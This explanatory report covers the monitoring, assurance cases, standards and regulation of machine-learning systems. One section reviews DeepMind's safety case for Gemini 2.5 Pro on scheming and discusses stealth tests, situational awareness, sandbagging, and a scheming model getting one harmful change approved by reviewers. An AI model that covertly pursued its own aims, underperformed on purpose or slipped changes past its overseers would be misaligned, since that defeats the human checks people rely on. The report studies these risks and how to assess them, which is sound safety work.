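The lower threshold finds the change ten days sooner, but a team with 20 measures would soon ignore its alarms. Sequential tests do better by adding up small excesses over several days. The calculation also wrongly assumes that invoices arrive independently. A large supplier may send 200 at the end of the month. Pan and colleagues warn that such dependence in streaming data undermines the standard tests.

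Drift in the inputs does not prove that the model has become less accurate. A new logo on an invoice, for example, may not affect accuracy at all. Accuracy can also fall without drift, as when a new tax rule makes old answers wrong while the invoices look exactly as before.

Engineers can detect an unannounced change in a supplier's model by regularly running a fixed set of tasks, called sentinel cases. These runs also expose changes in the team's own software or in a connected tool. Because the inputs are fixed, the runs cannot show that customers have started to send new kinds of input.

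Many teams also count how often reviewers override the model. This takes little effort, but automation bias can make the count misleading. If clerks become less attentive, they override the model less often, and it appears to improve. A more reliable method is to check a small random sample thoroughly, including cases that nobody flagged. With a sample of 500 invoices a month, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% would usually be obvious, since there would be about 20 errors instead of five.

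It is hard to establish how many teams do any of this. DNV, which offers assurance services, claims in *AssuranceOps* that most machine-learning teams can now release models reliably with continuous monitoring for drift. This is an impression, not a survey result, and it concerns teams' abilities more than their practice. The medical evidence is less encouraging. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic sepsis model before any independent evaluation, and Sánchez observes that clinicians cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population because they see alerts one patient at a time. He also cites a review of decision-support tools for high-risk pregnancy, which found few prospective studies of their effect on patients. Regulators require monitoring in some fields, but that is only indirect evidence that teams do it.

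### From incident reports to corrections

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. Pan and colleagues recommend the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a long-established procedure from reliability engineering. Staff report each failure in a standard form, engineers find the cause and change the system, and the team then checks whether the change worked.

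The first response should depend on the severity of the error. For an agent, Pan and colleagues suggest a scale that rises from extra logging to a pause, a request for confirmation, a block on the action and finally complete isolation of the system. To find the cause afterwards, engineers need a record of the model version, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called, the permissions that the software checked and what the human reviewer did. Without the version number, for example, they can't tell whether last month's update caused the failure.

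Correcting a failure may not require retraining the model. If the agent paid an invoice twice, the company could add a rule that blocks a second payment with the same invoice number. The engineers should also make the incident a sentinel case, so that they notice if an update brings the failure back, and revise the relevant row of the FMEA.

To judge whether the correction worked, the team has to compare rates. Suppose it recorded 12 duplicate payments in 60,000 invoices before the change and three in 20,000 afterwards. The count fell by 75%, but the rate fell only from 2 to 1.5 per 10,000, which could easily be chance. The team would need to keep counting before it relaxed any other safeguard.

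## What is an assurance case, and what makes one sound?

An assurance case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It explains how materials such as test results, a failure analysis, a list of safeguards and a monitoring plan together support that claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Regulations for nuclear energy and air-traffic control have long required safety cases, and newer standards such as UL 4600 also promote them.

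### The parts of a case

The basic unit of an assurance case is a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in daylight". Evidence is something that others can inspect, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the bridge between evidence and claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Authors can easily leave the argument out because the connection seems obvious to them. If a report shows that the detector found 97% of the signs in a set of photographs, the argument has to explain why those photographs are a fair sample of what the camera will see.

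The author also records context and assumptions. Context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, such as which roads and which software version. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without trying to prove, for example that the hazard analysis found every way a missed sign can cause a crash.

A test report can rarely support an important claim directly, so engineers split each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the result as a hierarchy in which each claim serves as evidence for the one above. Engineers usually draw it as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles are claims, circles are evidence, and parallelograms explain how a claim is split. Context goes in rounded boxes at the side and assumptions in ovals marked A. A diamond under a claim means it still needs support. Another common notation, Claims,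 Arguments, Evidence (CAE), gives each argument its own node, which makes a missing argument easier to notice.

The smaller claims in the tree usually support the larger one without proving it, as *CoDefeater* (2024) explains. A reviewer can therefore accept every claim at the bottom and still have good reason to reject the one at the top.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such a case for a machine-learning component. It is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for language models. Each of its six stages produces evidence for a particular claim.

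| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system and its environment, and requirements from the hazard analysis |
| Safety requirements | The requirements on the model capture the intent of those on the component | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets them |
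| Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| Model learning | The team developed the model in an adequate way | A log of design choices, and results on internal test data |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development | Independent test results and, where feasible, formal proofs |
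| Deployment | The requirements still hold when the model runs in the real system | Integration tests, a log of assumptions about hardware and inputs, and monitoring |

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the method with a detector that finds stop signs for a driverless car in the UK. Scoping begins with the car as a whole. The team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and uses that limit to work out what the detector must do. It must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must locate real signs to within 1.2 metres.

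A rough calculation suggests that the first of these figures is reasonable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in four seconds, and a camera would take 60 frames in that time if it ran at 15 frames per second. Even if the detector misses the first three frames, the most the requirement allows, the car still has 76 metres left and needs 73 to stop on the wet road described in the previous section.

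The team then translates the requirements into terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues require the sign detector to score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines the share of signs it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels they list for these six features give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that can occur in practice.

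In the example, the available images come from Germany and from a different camera, and too few show heavy rain. The team removes road signs that the UK does not use, argues that the two cameras are comparable and adds synthetic images of rain. It starts from a network used in an autonomous truck, trains many candidates and selects the one with the best balance of missed signs and false detections. It then verifies the model on separate data, concentrating on hard cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The model must be compressed to run on the car's computer, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer before release.

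### One branch, and the doubts that could break it

Here is one branch of such a case, from the top claim down to a test. The test result is invented.

- **Claim:** The detector meets its safety requirements on UK roads. *Context:* the car, roads and weather that the scoping documents describe. *Assumption:* the hazard analysis produced the right requirements.
  - **Claim:** It detects any stop sign on the car's path in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres.
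    - **Claim:** It does so on images that the developers never used.
      - **Evidence:** In an independent test, a car approached 400 stop signs and filmed each in 60 frames. The detector found the sign in 23,280 of the 24,000 frames, or 97%.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could invalidate a step in such an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a report that the car drove past a stop sign. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as careless labelling of the test images. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

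The 97% has a serious undercutting defeater, which is that the misses could be concentrated at a few signs. The detector missed 720 frames. If these are spread evenly, it missed about two frames per sign, which is harmless. But if they are all 60 frames of 12 signs behind overgrown hedges, the car would have driven straight through 12 junctions. The team can find out by counting the misses for each sign. If no sign has more than three, the defeater is refuted. Even then, by the bound for failure-free tests, 400 signs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.75% per sign. If the car meets 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a rate of 0.75% would mean a failure about every 6,700 miles, and a careful driver probably does better.

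Each stage of AMLAS has doubts of its own. This table gives one for each.

| Stage | Doubt | Does the evidence answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The description of the roads leaves out stop signs that workers hold up by hand | No. The team must add them or keep the car away from roadworks |
| Safety requirements | A detector can score 0.90 and still miss 10% of signs | No. The team needs a different measure or a higher threshold |
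| Data | German signs stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left | No. Removing foreign signs does not help, and mirroring the images would reverse the lettering |
| Model learning | The best of many candidates may only have been lucky on the internal test | Yes. The verification data are independent |
| Verification | Artificial fog may not look like real fog to the network | Not until the team compares the two |
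| Deployment | Compression may have made the model worse | Yes. The team repeats the tests on the car's own computer |

The doubt about the requirements follows from how the score works. For a single class of object, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision $p$ (the share of detections that are right) against recall $r$ (the share of signs found). A detector that finds 90% of signs without a false detection, and never finds the rest, scores

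$$\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90.$$

It passes, although it breaks the 95% requirement that the score was supposed to represent. Paterson and colleagues do say that a team must justify its threshold by showing that all three original requirements are met, which the team could not do for a threshold of 0.90.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must refute every defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument to overcome it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this, the case is incomplete and its top claim has no support. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of assurance case, says that the case itself should record the search for defeaters, just as engineers keep a log of hazards. Later teams can then see which doubts their predecessors considered and why they dismissed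 them.

### Criticisms of assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. *Assurance 2.0* accepts that confirmation bias is a concern and considers competent external reviewers a good defence. But reviewers usually come in only periodically and late, when changes are expensive. The manifesto therefore also recommends a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false, which the team can write much earlier. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats personal bias itself as a possible defeater. Neither measure replaces external reviewers, because the team whose judgement is in question still chooses which doubts to record.

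A case can also turn into paperwork. AMLAS has 18 activities and 36 labelled inputs and outputs, and a team could complete all of them without anyone asking which side of the road the signs were on. *Assurance 2.0* criticises long cases full of unnecessary evidence that authors include just in case. A case works only in an organisation that uses it to understand its risks, and an outsider can't tell from the documents alone whether the organisation does. A better sign is a decision that changed because of the case, such as a delayed release or a smaller operating domain.

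Attempts to put a number on confidence have a different problem, which is that the result depends mostly on an assumption nobody can check about how the doubts are related. Suppose a top claim depends on ten steps, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If all ten doubts have the same cause, confidence is 95%, and if no two of them can be true together, it is 50%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a finding by the researchers Graydon and Holloway that methods for quantifying confidence can produce implausible results. Practitioners can also find the results of confidence assessments hard to interpret and act on, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024).

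One alternative is to argue about confidence in words. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes an approach in which the writer of the case attaches a separate confidence argument to each important link, giving the grounds for trusting it, naming the remaining gaps and explaining why they are tolerable. For the stop signs, one such gap would be the difference between the German and British roads. A reader learns more from such an argument than from "95%". Numbers remain useful where they come from data, as with the 400 signs.

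The hardest criticism to answer is that little evidence shows that assurance cases make systems safer. Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and a wildfire alert system. These applications show that the method is usable, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues say that their evaluation is still under way and will consist of case studies. A newer proposal, *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), sets out 20 principles and reports a workshop where practitioners judged whether the principles looked sensible. Nuclear power, rail and aviation have used assurance cases for decades, but they also adopted many other safety measures, so it is hard to tell how much the cases contributed. A controlled comparison would need many similar systems and years of accident data. It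 would be easier to plant errors in a set of assurance cases and count how many the reviewers find.

Some evidence that assurance cases are useful comes from teams that keep them up to date during operation. AMLAS specifies two kinds of monitoring: checks that the running model still meets its requirements, and slower monitoring for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. When a team applied AMLAS to software for diagnosing prostate cancer, it discovered a new hazard after deployment. The software could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team revisited its hazard analysis even though the classifications it had tested were correct.

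### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims, but did not try to prove that it had none.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so a critic has to dispute at least one premise.

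*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that used the methods of *Assurance 2.0*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and structuring it clearly, but found that it left out much of what a deployment decision would need.

- **Purpose.** The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research.
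- **Severe harm.** DeepMind did not define it. The reviewers adopted their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.
- **The system.** The case did not specify whether it covered only the model or also its tools, memory and monitors. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees.
- **Supporting analysis.** They found no hazard log, no target for acceptable risk and no estimate of the risk that remained.

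The reviewers also disputed the first part of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update that nobody had tried to hide crashed 8.5 million computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after an error in deploying code. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, and both events were accidents, not sabotage. CrowdStrike is still a strong counterexample, since a scheming model might need only one harmful change that the people checking its work approve.

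The tests supported the second part only weakly. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

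The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or flaws in the argument, and say DeepMind had already identified ten of them. DeepMind had noticed, for example, that its tests might be too specific and that AI-generated code might get less scrutiny than human work. Several of the defeaters the reviewers added concern the claim itself, including that it was broader than the evidence and that other people or software could supply the information the model lacked. Insiders may find such flaws harder to see because they already know what they meant by the claim.

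The review has limits too. Bloomfield co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, and some of the listed faults are departures from its conventions. For instance, the reviewers object to an argument that relies on the model lacking either stealth or awareness. That form is logically sound, though arguing that the model lacks both would leave more margin for error. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which it may not have been meant to meet. They showed that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model could cause it.

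DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but does not appear to have published a reply. The case covered only the model's immediate successors within four months, so it had lapsed by the time the review appeared in April 2026.

The review took about four person-months, which is a long time for a company close to a release. Much of that effort went into reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published. Many of the main doubts were apparent on a first reading. The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further.

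### Reusable structures

A standard form might have prompted DeepMind to provide the information the reviewers found missing, if much of it was basic. Lee and colleagues propose such forms for AI systems. Their templates lay out the claims, arguments and evidence of a whole case, and their patterns are smaller arguments for recurring problems. The patterns cover abilities that developers discover only after training, systems whose tasks have no agreed right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

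They apply the approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Experts can disagree about which bid is best, so the team may have no agreed answers to test against. It can argue instead that the system does no worse than the existing process. This is often the only practical comparison, but the claim then depends on how good the existing process is. If human panels routinely favour large firms, a system that matches them will do the same.

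A template would have helped with some gaps in the DeepMind case, such as the missing purpose and the undefined system, but it could not have settled whether severe harm requires stealth. A reusable form can also be left incomplete. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is about "AI model X in deployment Y", and the reviewers point out that nobody filled in the blanks. GSN templates put such blanks in curly brackets and mark the box to show readers that the work is unfinished. Paterson and colleagues, who rely on reusable patterns themselves, warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

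*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is more critical of how AI developers write safety cases. It argues for returning to the methods of established safety engineering and illustrates them with two hazardous events: a model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model pretending to share its developers' aims. The two approaches are compatible if a team identifies its hazards before looking for a template that fits, because a team that starts with the template may never consider a hazard the template leaves out.

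Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in an assurance case to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system even when a supplier changes its model without notice. For the tender system, a shift in its scores on sentinel cases could trigger a review of the claim that it does no worse than the human panel. Someone would still have to decide whether to suspend the system while the team investigates.

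## What do standards, regulators and auditors require?

A team that builds or buys a learned system will come across certificates, approvals, declarations of conformity and audit reports. These documents come from five kinds of instrument, and few include a failure rate.

| Instrument | What it covers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system standard | How an organisation sets policies, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems | ISO/IEC 42001 | How well any one model works |
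| Technical standard | A method, measure or design requirement for a product | ISO 21448, UL 4600 | Often, what level of performance is good enough |
| Product approval | One product for one stated use, judged on evidence from its maker | US authorisation of a medical device | Performance at a particular site |
| Law | Duties, and penalties for breaching them | The EU AI Act | Much of the technical detail |
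| Third-party audit | Whatever the client and the auditor agree on | An audit of a hiring tool for bias | Everything outside the agreement |

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The National Academies committee distinguishes horizontal standards, which cover one technology in every industry, from vertical ones, which cover a single industry.

A technical document can be narrow. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes 18 measures of data quality from the European standards body ETSI, each with a formula. When researchers applied them to US census data, one measure flagged possible bias because about 31% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners. That gap may accurately reflect what people earned. A team can use the measure to decide where to look, but cannot use it to show how often a model trained on the data would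 fail.

### What a management-system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it has an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, assigns responsibility, reviews its own work and acts on what it finds.

A certified company chooses its own performance targets. Suppose two certified companies sell sepsis models. One releases a model only if it misses fewer than 20% of cases, and the other allows it to miss up to 60%. Both can keep their certificates if each wrote down its target, justified it, tested against it and followed its own procedure for approving the result.

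Auditors also work from samples. If a company runs 40 models and the auditor examines the files of five, the model a particular buyer wants has a one in eight chance of being included. Even then, the auditor checks that the company tested the model, but does not repeat the test. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that risk-management frameworks can guide the engineering process but cannot replace measured results for the exact configuration that a team deploys.

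The certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a company with a working incident procedure is more likely to notice a fault and tell its customers. The buyer should read the scope statement, since a certificate may cover only one division of the company, and ask separately for test results on the version it will receive.

### Four sectors compared

Sectors differ most in who judges the evidence and what happens when the maker changes the model.

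| Sector | Evidence | Who judges it | Updates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Hazard analysis, scenario tests and a safety case | In the US, the maker, with regulators able to order recalls. In Europe, an approval authority | In Europe, the maker needs an approved process for software updates | No agreed limit on perception errors |
| Aviation | A documented development process, stricter where a failure would do more harm | The aviation authority, before the product enters service | The authority approves major changes | Rules for learned components are unfinished |
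| Medical devices (US) | Tests on patient data for a stated use | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale | A new submission, or a change plan that FDA has already reviewed | Little public detail about the patients in the tests |
| Industrial machinery | Failure-rate targets and prescribed methods | The maker, often with a hired certifier | The maker reassesses whatever the change affects | No settled list of methods that are good enough for neural networks |

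Some of the texts described below were still drafts at the end of 2025, with final versions expected in 2026 or later, so it is worth checking a text's current status before citing it.

#### Road vehicles

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A neural network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, where the system works as built but is not capable enough for the situation.

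The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the operating domain. They look for unknown ones with test drives and simulation. The maker sets the criterion for ending the search. If it accepts one hazardous event per million hours, it needs about 3 million hours of testing without one, according to the bound for failure-free tests. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so the argument that engineers have searched enough depends partly on how rarely they still find new ones.

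ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components, with requirements for the data, the training and the safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews within three years and must eventually convert into a more permanent type or withdraw.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. Its third edition (2023) added self-driving trucks. The National Academies committee considers the standard a good example of how to link each safety claim to evidence. UL 4600 lists many topics the safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no minimum for on-road performance. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy much of the standard by arguing thoroughly for a low safety target.

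In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules and can sell a car without meeting any of these standards. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. Under UN Regulation 156, manufacturers there also need an approved process for managing software updates, and must have the vehicle's approval extended if an update affects the approved features.

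#### Aviation

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Since no test can show this for software, they judge the development process. The usual software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace the code to written requirements, but they cannot trace a neural network's parameters in that way.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes an approach called learning assurance, in which the applicant documents and checks the data, the training and the behaviour of the trained model instead of tracing individual parameters. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers two levels of AI: systems that assist a person and systems that work with a person as a team. It does not cover more autonomous systems or models that continue to learn in service.

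In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a further proposal to apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint process standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. Until authorities recognise such a standard, a company that wants approval for a learned component has to agree on a method with the authority case by case.

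Aviation regulators are stricter than those in the car industry and have fewer products to assess. The AMLAS method could help an applicant organise its evidence, but the regulator would still have to decide whether that evidence is enough.

#### Medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to make a new submission to FDA. This suits a device that changes every few years but discourages frequent retraining. The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts:

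- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and release them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Any change outside the plan is subject to the usual rules. The guidance is a recommendation, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that complies with the law.

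Imvaria's Fibresolve, for example, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the output as additional information for a referral, to be used within a wider diagnostic assessment. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

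Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, report the test of this update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan had fixed the criteria in advance. Sensitivity had to be above 30%, and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that the software correctly clears) above 80%. Statistical tests also had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in either figure.

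| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease found | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, which is good evidence that the update did not make the software much worse, but only weak evidence of an improvement. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

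The 10-point margin is generous for software that finds 41% of cases. With data this precise, an update that lost about five points of sensitivity could still have met it. The 30% minimum is stricter than it looks, because the manufacturer has to exceed it by more than chance would explain. To do that, the software must find about 33 of the 83 patients, and version 1 found only 34. A fixed minimum also prevents a series of slightly worse updates from gradually degrading the device.

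Some hospitals would learn little from the overall figures. Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans, and only 40 of the patients with such scans had the disease. Version 1 found 22 of them and version 2 found 23. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of normal, both versions found 11.8% of cases. A clinic that sees mostly early disease would therefore gain little from either version.

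The public record is slightly unclear about which authorisation covered the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe it as part of the original authorisation, but an FDA (2025) database entry lists an authorised plan under a separate clearance dated 7 November 2025.

Change plans remain uncommon. Of 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Only 73 of the public summaries gave the sex of the patients in the tests, and 26 gave their race or ethnicity. A hospital often can't tell from a summary whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like its own.

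#### Industrial machinery

IEC 61508 is the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that stop a robot when somebody walks into its path. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows less than one per 100 million hours.

Testing can feasibly demonstrate the lowest level. This takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 machines would accumulate in just over four months. At higher levels, engineers rely on the standard's list of recommended techniques for software, many of which assume a written specification.

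ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, considers how these ideas apply to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. A small decision tree that an engineer can check completely might be an example.
- Class II technology cannot meet them fully, but additional measures can make up for the shortfall.
- Class III technology has no known set of measures that would be enough.

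It also considers how closely the AI is involved in safety, from making the safety decision to having no influence on it. A network that is acceptable for planning a robot's route might be unacceptable as the only means of detecting people.

A technical report like this one contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts that will contain requirements, but it was still in draft at the end of 2025.

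For now, a factory can often avoid the problem by leaving the safety function to a conventional device. For example, a certified laser scanner stops a robot when somebody comes near, while a neural network slows the robot earlier to avoid unnecessary stops. The safety certificate applies to the scanner and provides no evidence about the network.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across sectors and places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own sector's laws. A system that reads supplier invoices would normally not be high-risk, so the duties described here would not apply.

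In 2026 the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although special rules apply to public authorities.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no numerical thresholds. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. A buyer can compare this information with its own operating domain, which Workado's customers could not do with the 98% figure.

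Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and so that they remain aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors these people catch. Given how often experienced radiologists accepted wrong advice, awareness of automation bias seems a weak safeguard without such a measurement.

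For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies have a larger role for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment. This exception resembles an FDA change plan, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The EU's medical device law also has no exact equivalent of a "substantial modification", so a manufacturer may have to analyse one update under two different tests.

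Harmonised standards are supposed to turn duties such as "appropriate accuracy" into something engineers can check. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the corresponding duty. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. Their first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. They hoped to finish the main standards around the end of 2026. The lack of standards was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay.

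The first draft covers a management system, so it has the same limit as ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers will learn more from the planned standards on accuracy and robustness, though even these may specify how to choose and report a measure without setting a required level. A single required level for every high-risk use would make little sense, because a missed cancer and a misread job application have very different consequences.

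### NIST's framework and its draft on testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector. It groups risk management into four functions: govern (responsibilities and policies), map (the system's context and possible harms), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (decisions about the risks). NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes would have little effect on the parts about measuring reliability.

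A newer draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), goes into more detail about testing. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the framework's four stages, an organisation defines what it wants to find out, designs tests for that purpose, runs them and examines whether the results answer the question. The framework covers predictive models and agents.

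The invoice company, for example, might test the model on last month's scans and also test its safeguards against hidden instructions and planted errors. It would still have to decide for itself what results are good enough.

The comment period for this draft closed on 6 October 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes a separate draft on making benchmark tests of language models valid and reproducible. The comment period for that draft closed in March 2026, and neither draft creates a certificate.

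### The market for outside assurance

An organisation that lacks the skills to test a system can pay someone else to do it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and estimates that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappear. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. Assurance also includes work that developers and users of AI do on their own systems, and independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

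Buyers have trouble judging the quality of these services. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in its summary of the roadmap that it is unclear what standards assurance should meet. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the organisations that issue certificates, had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance, so buyers had little way of knowing whether a certificate reflected good work.

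Assurance firms also report difficulty finding people who understand machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards. The trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), puts the workforce at over 12,000 but says the profession has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK has an interest in the market's growth, since it represents companies in the market and helps to deliver the roadmap, and this makes its criticism of the profession more persuasive.

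Access to information may be the hardest problem. An auditor needs test data, failure records and details of the model, which the developer may regard as trade secrets. The external review of DeepMind's safety case shows how much effort it takes to reconstruct what a developer has not published. A deployer that rents a model is in an even weaker position, because it cannot give its auditor documents it never received from its supplier. It can ask for access in the contract, but a small customer has little leverage over a large supplier.

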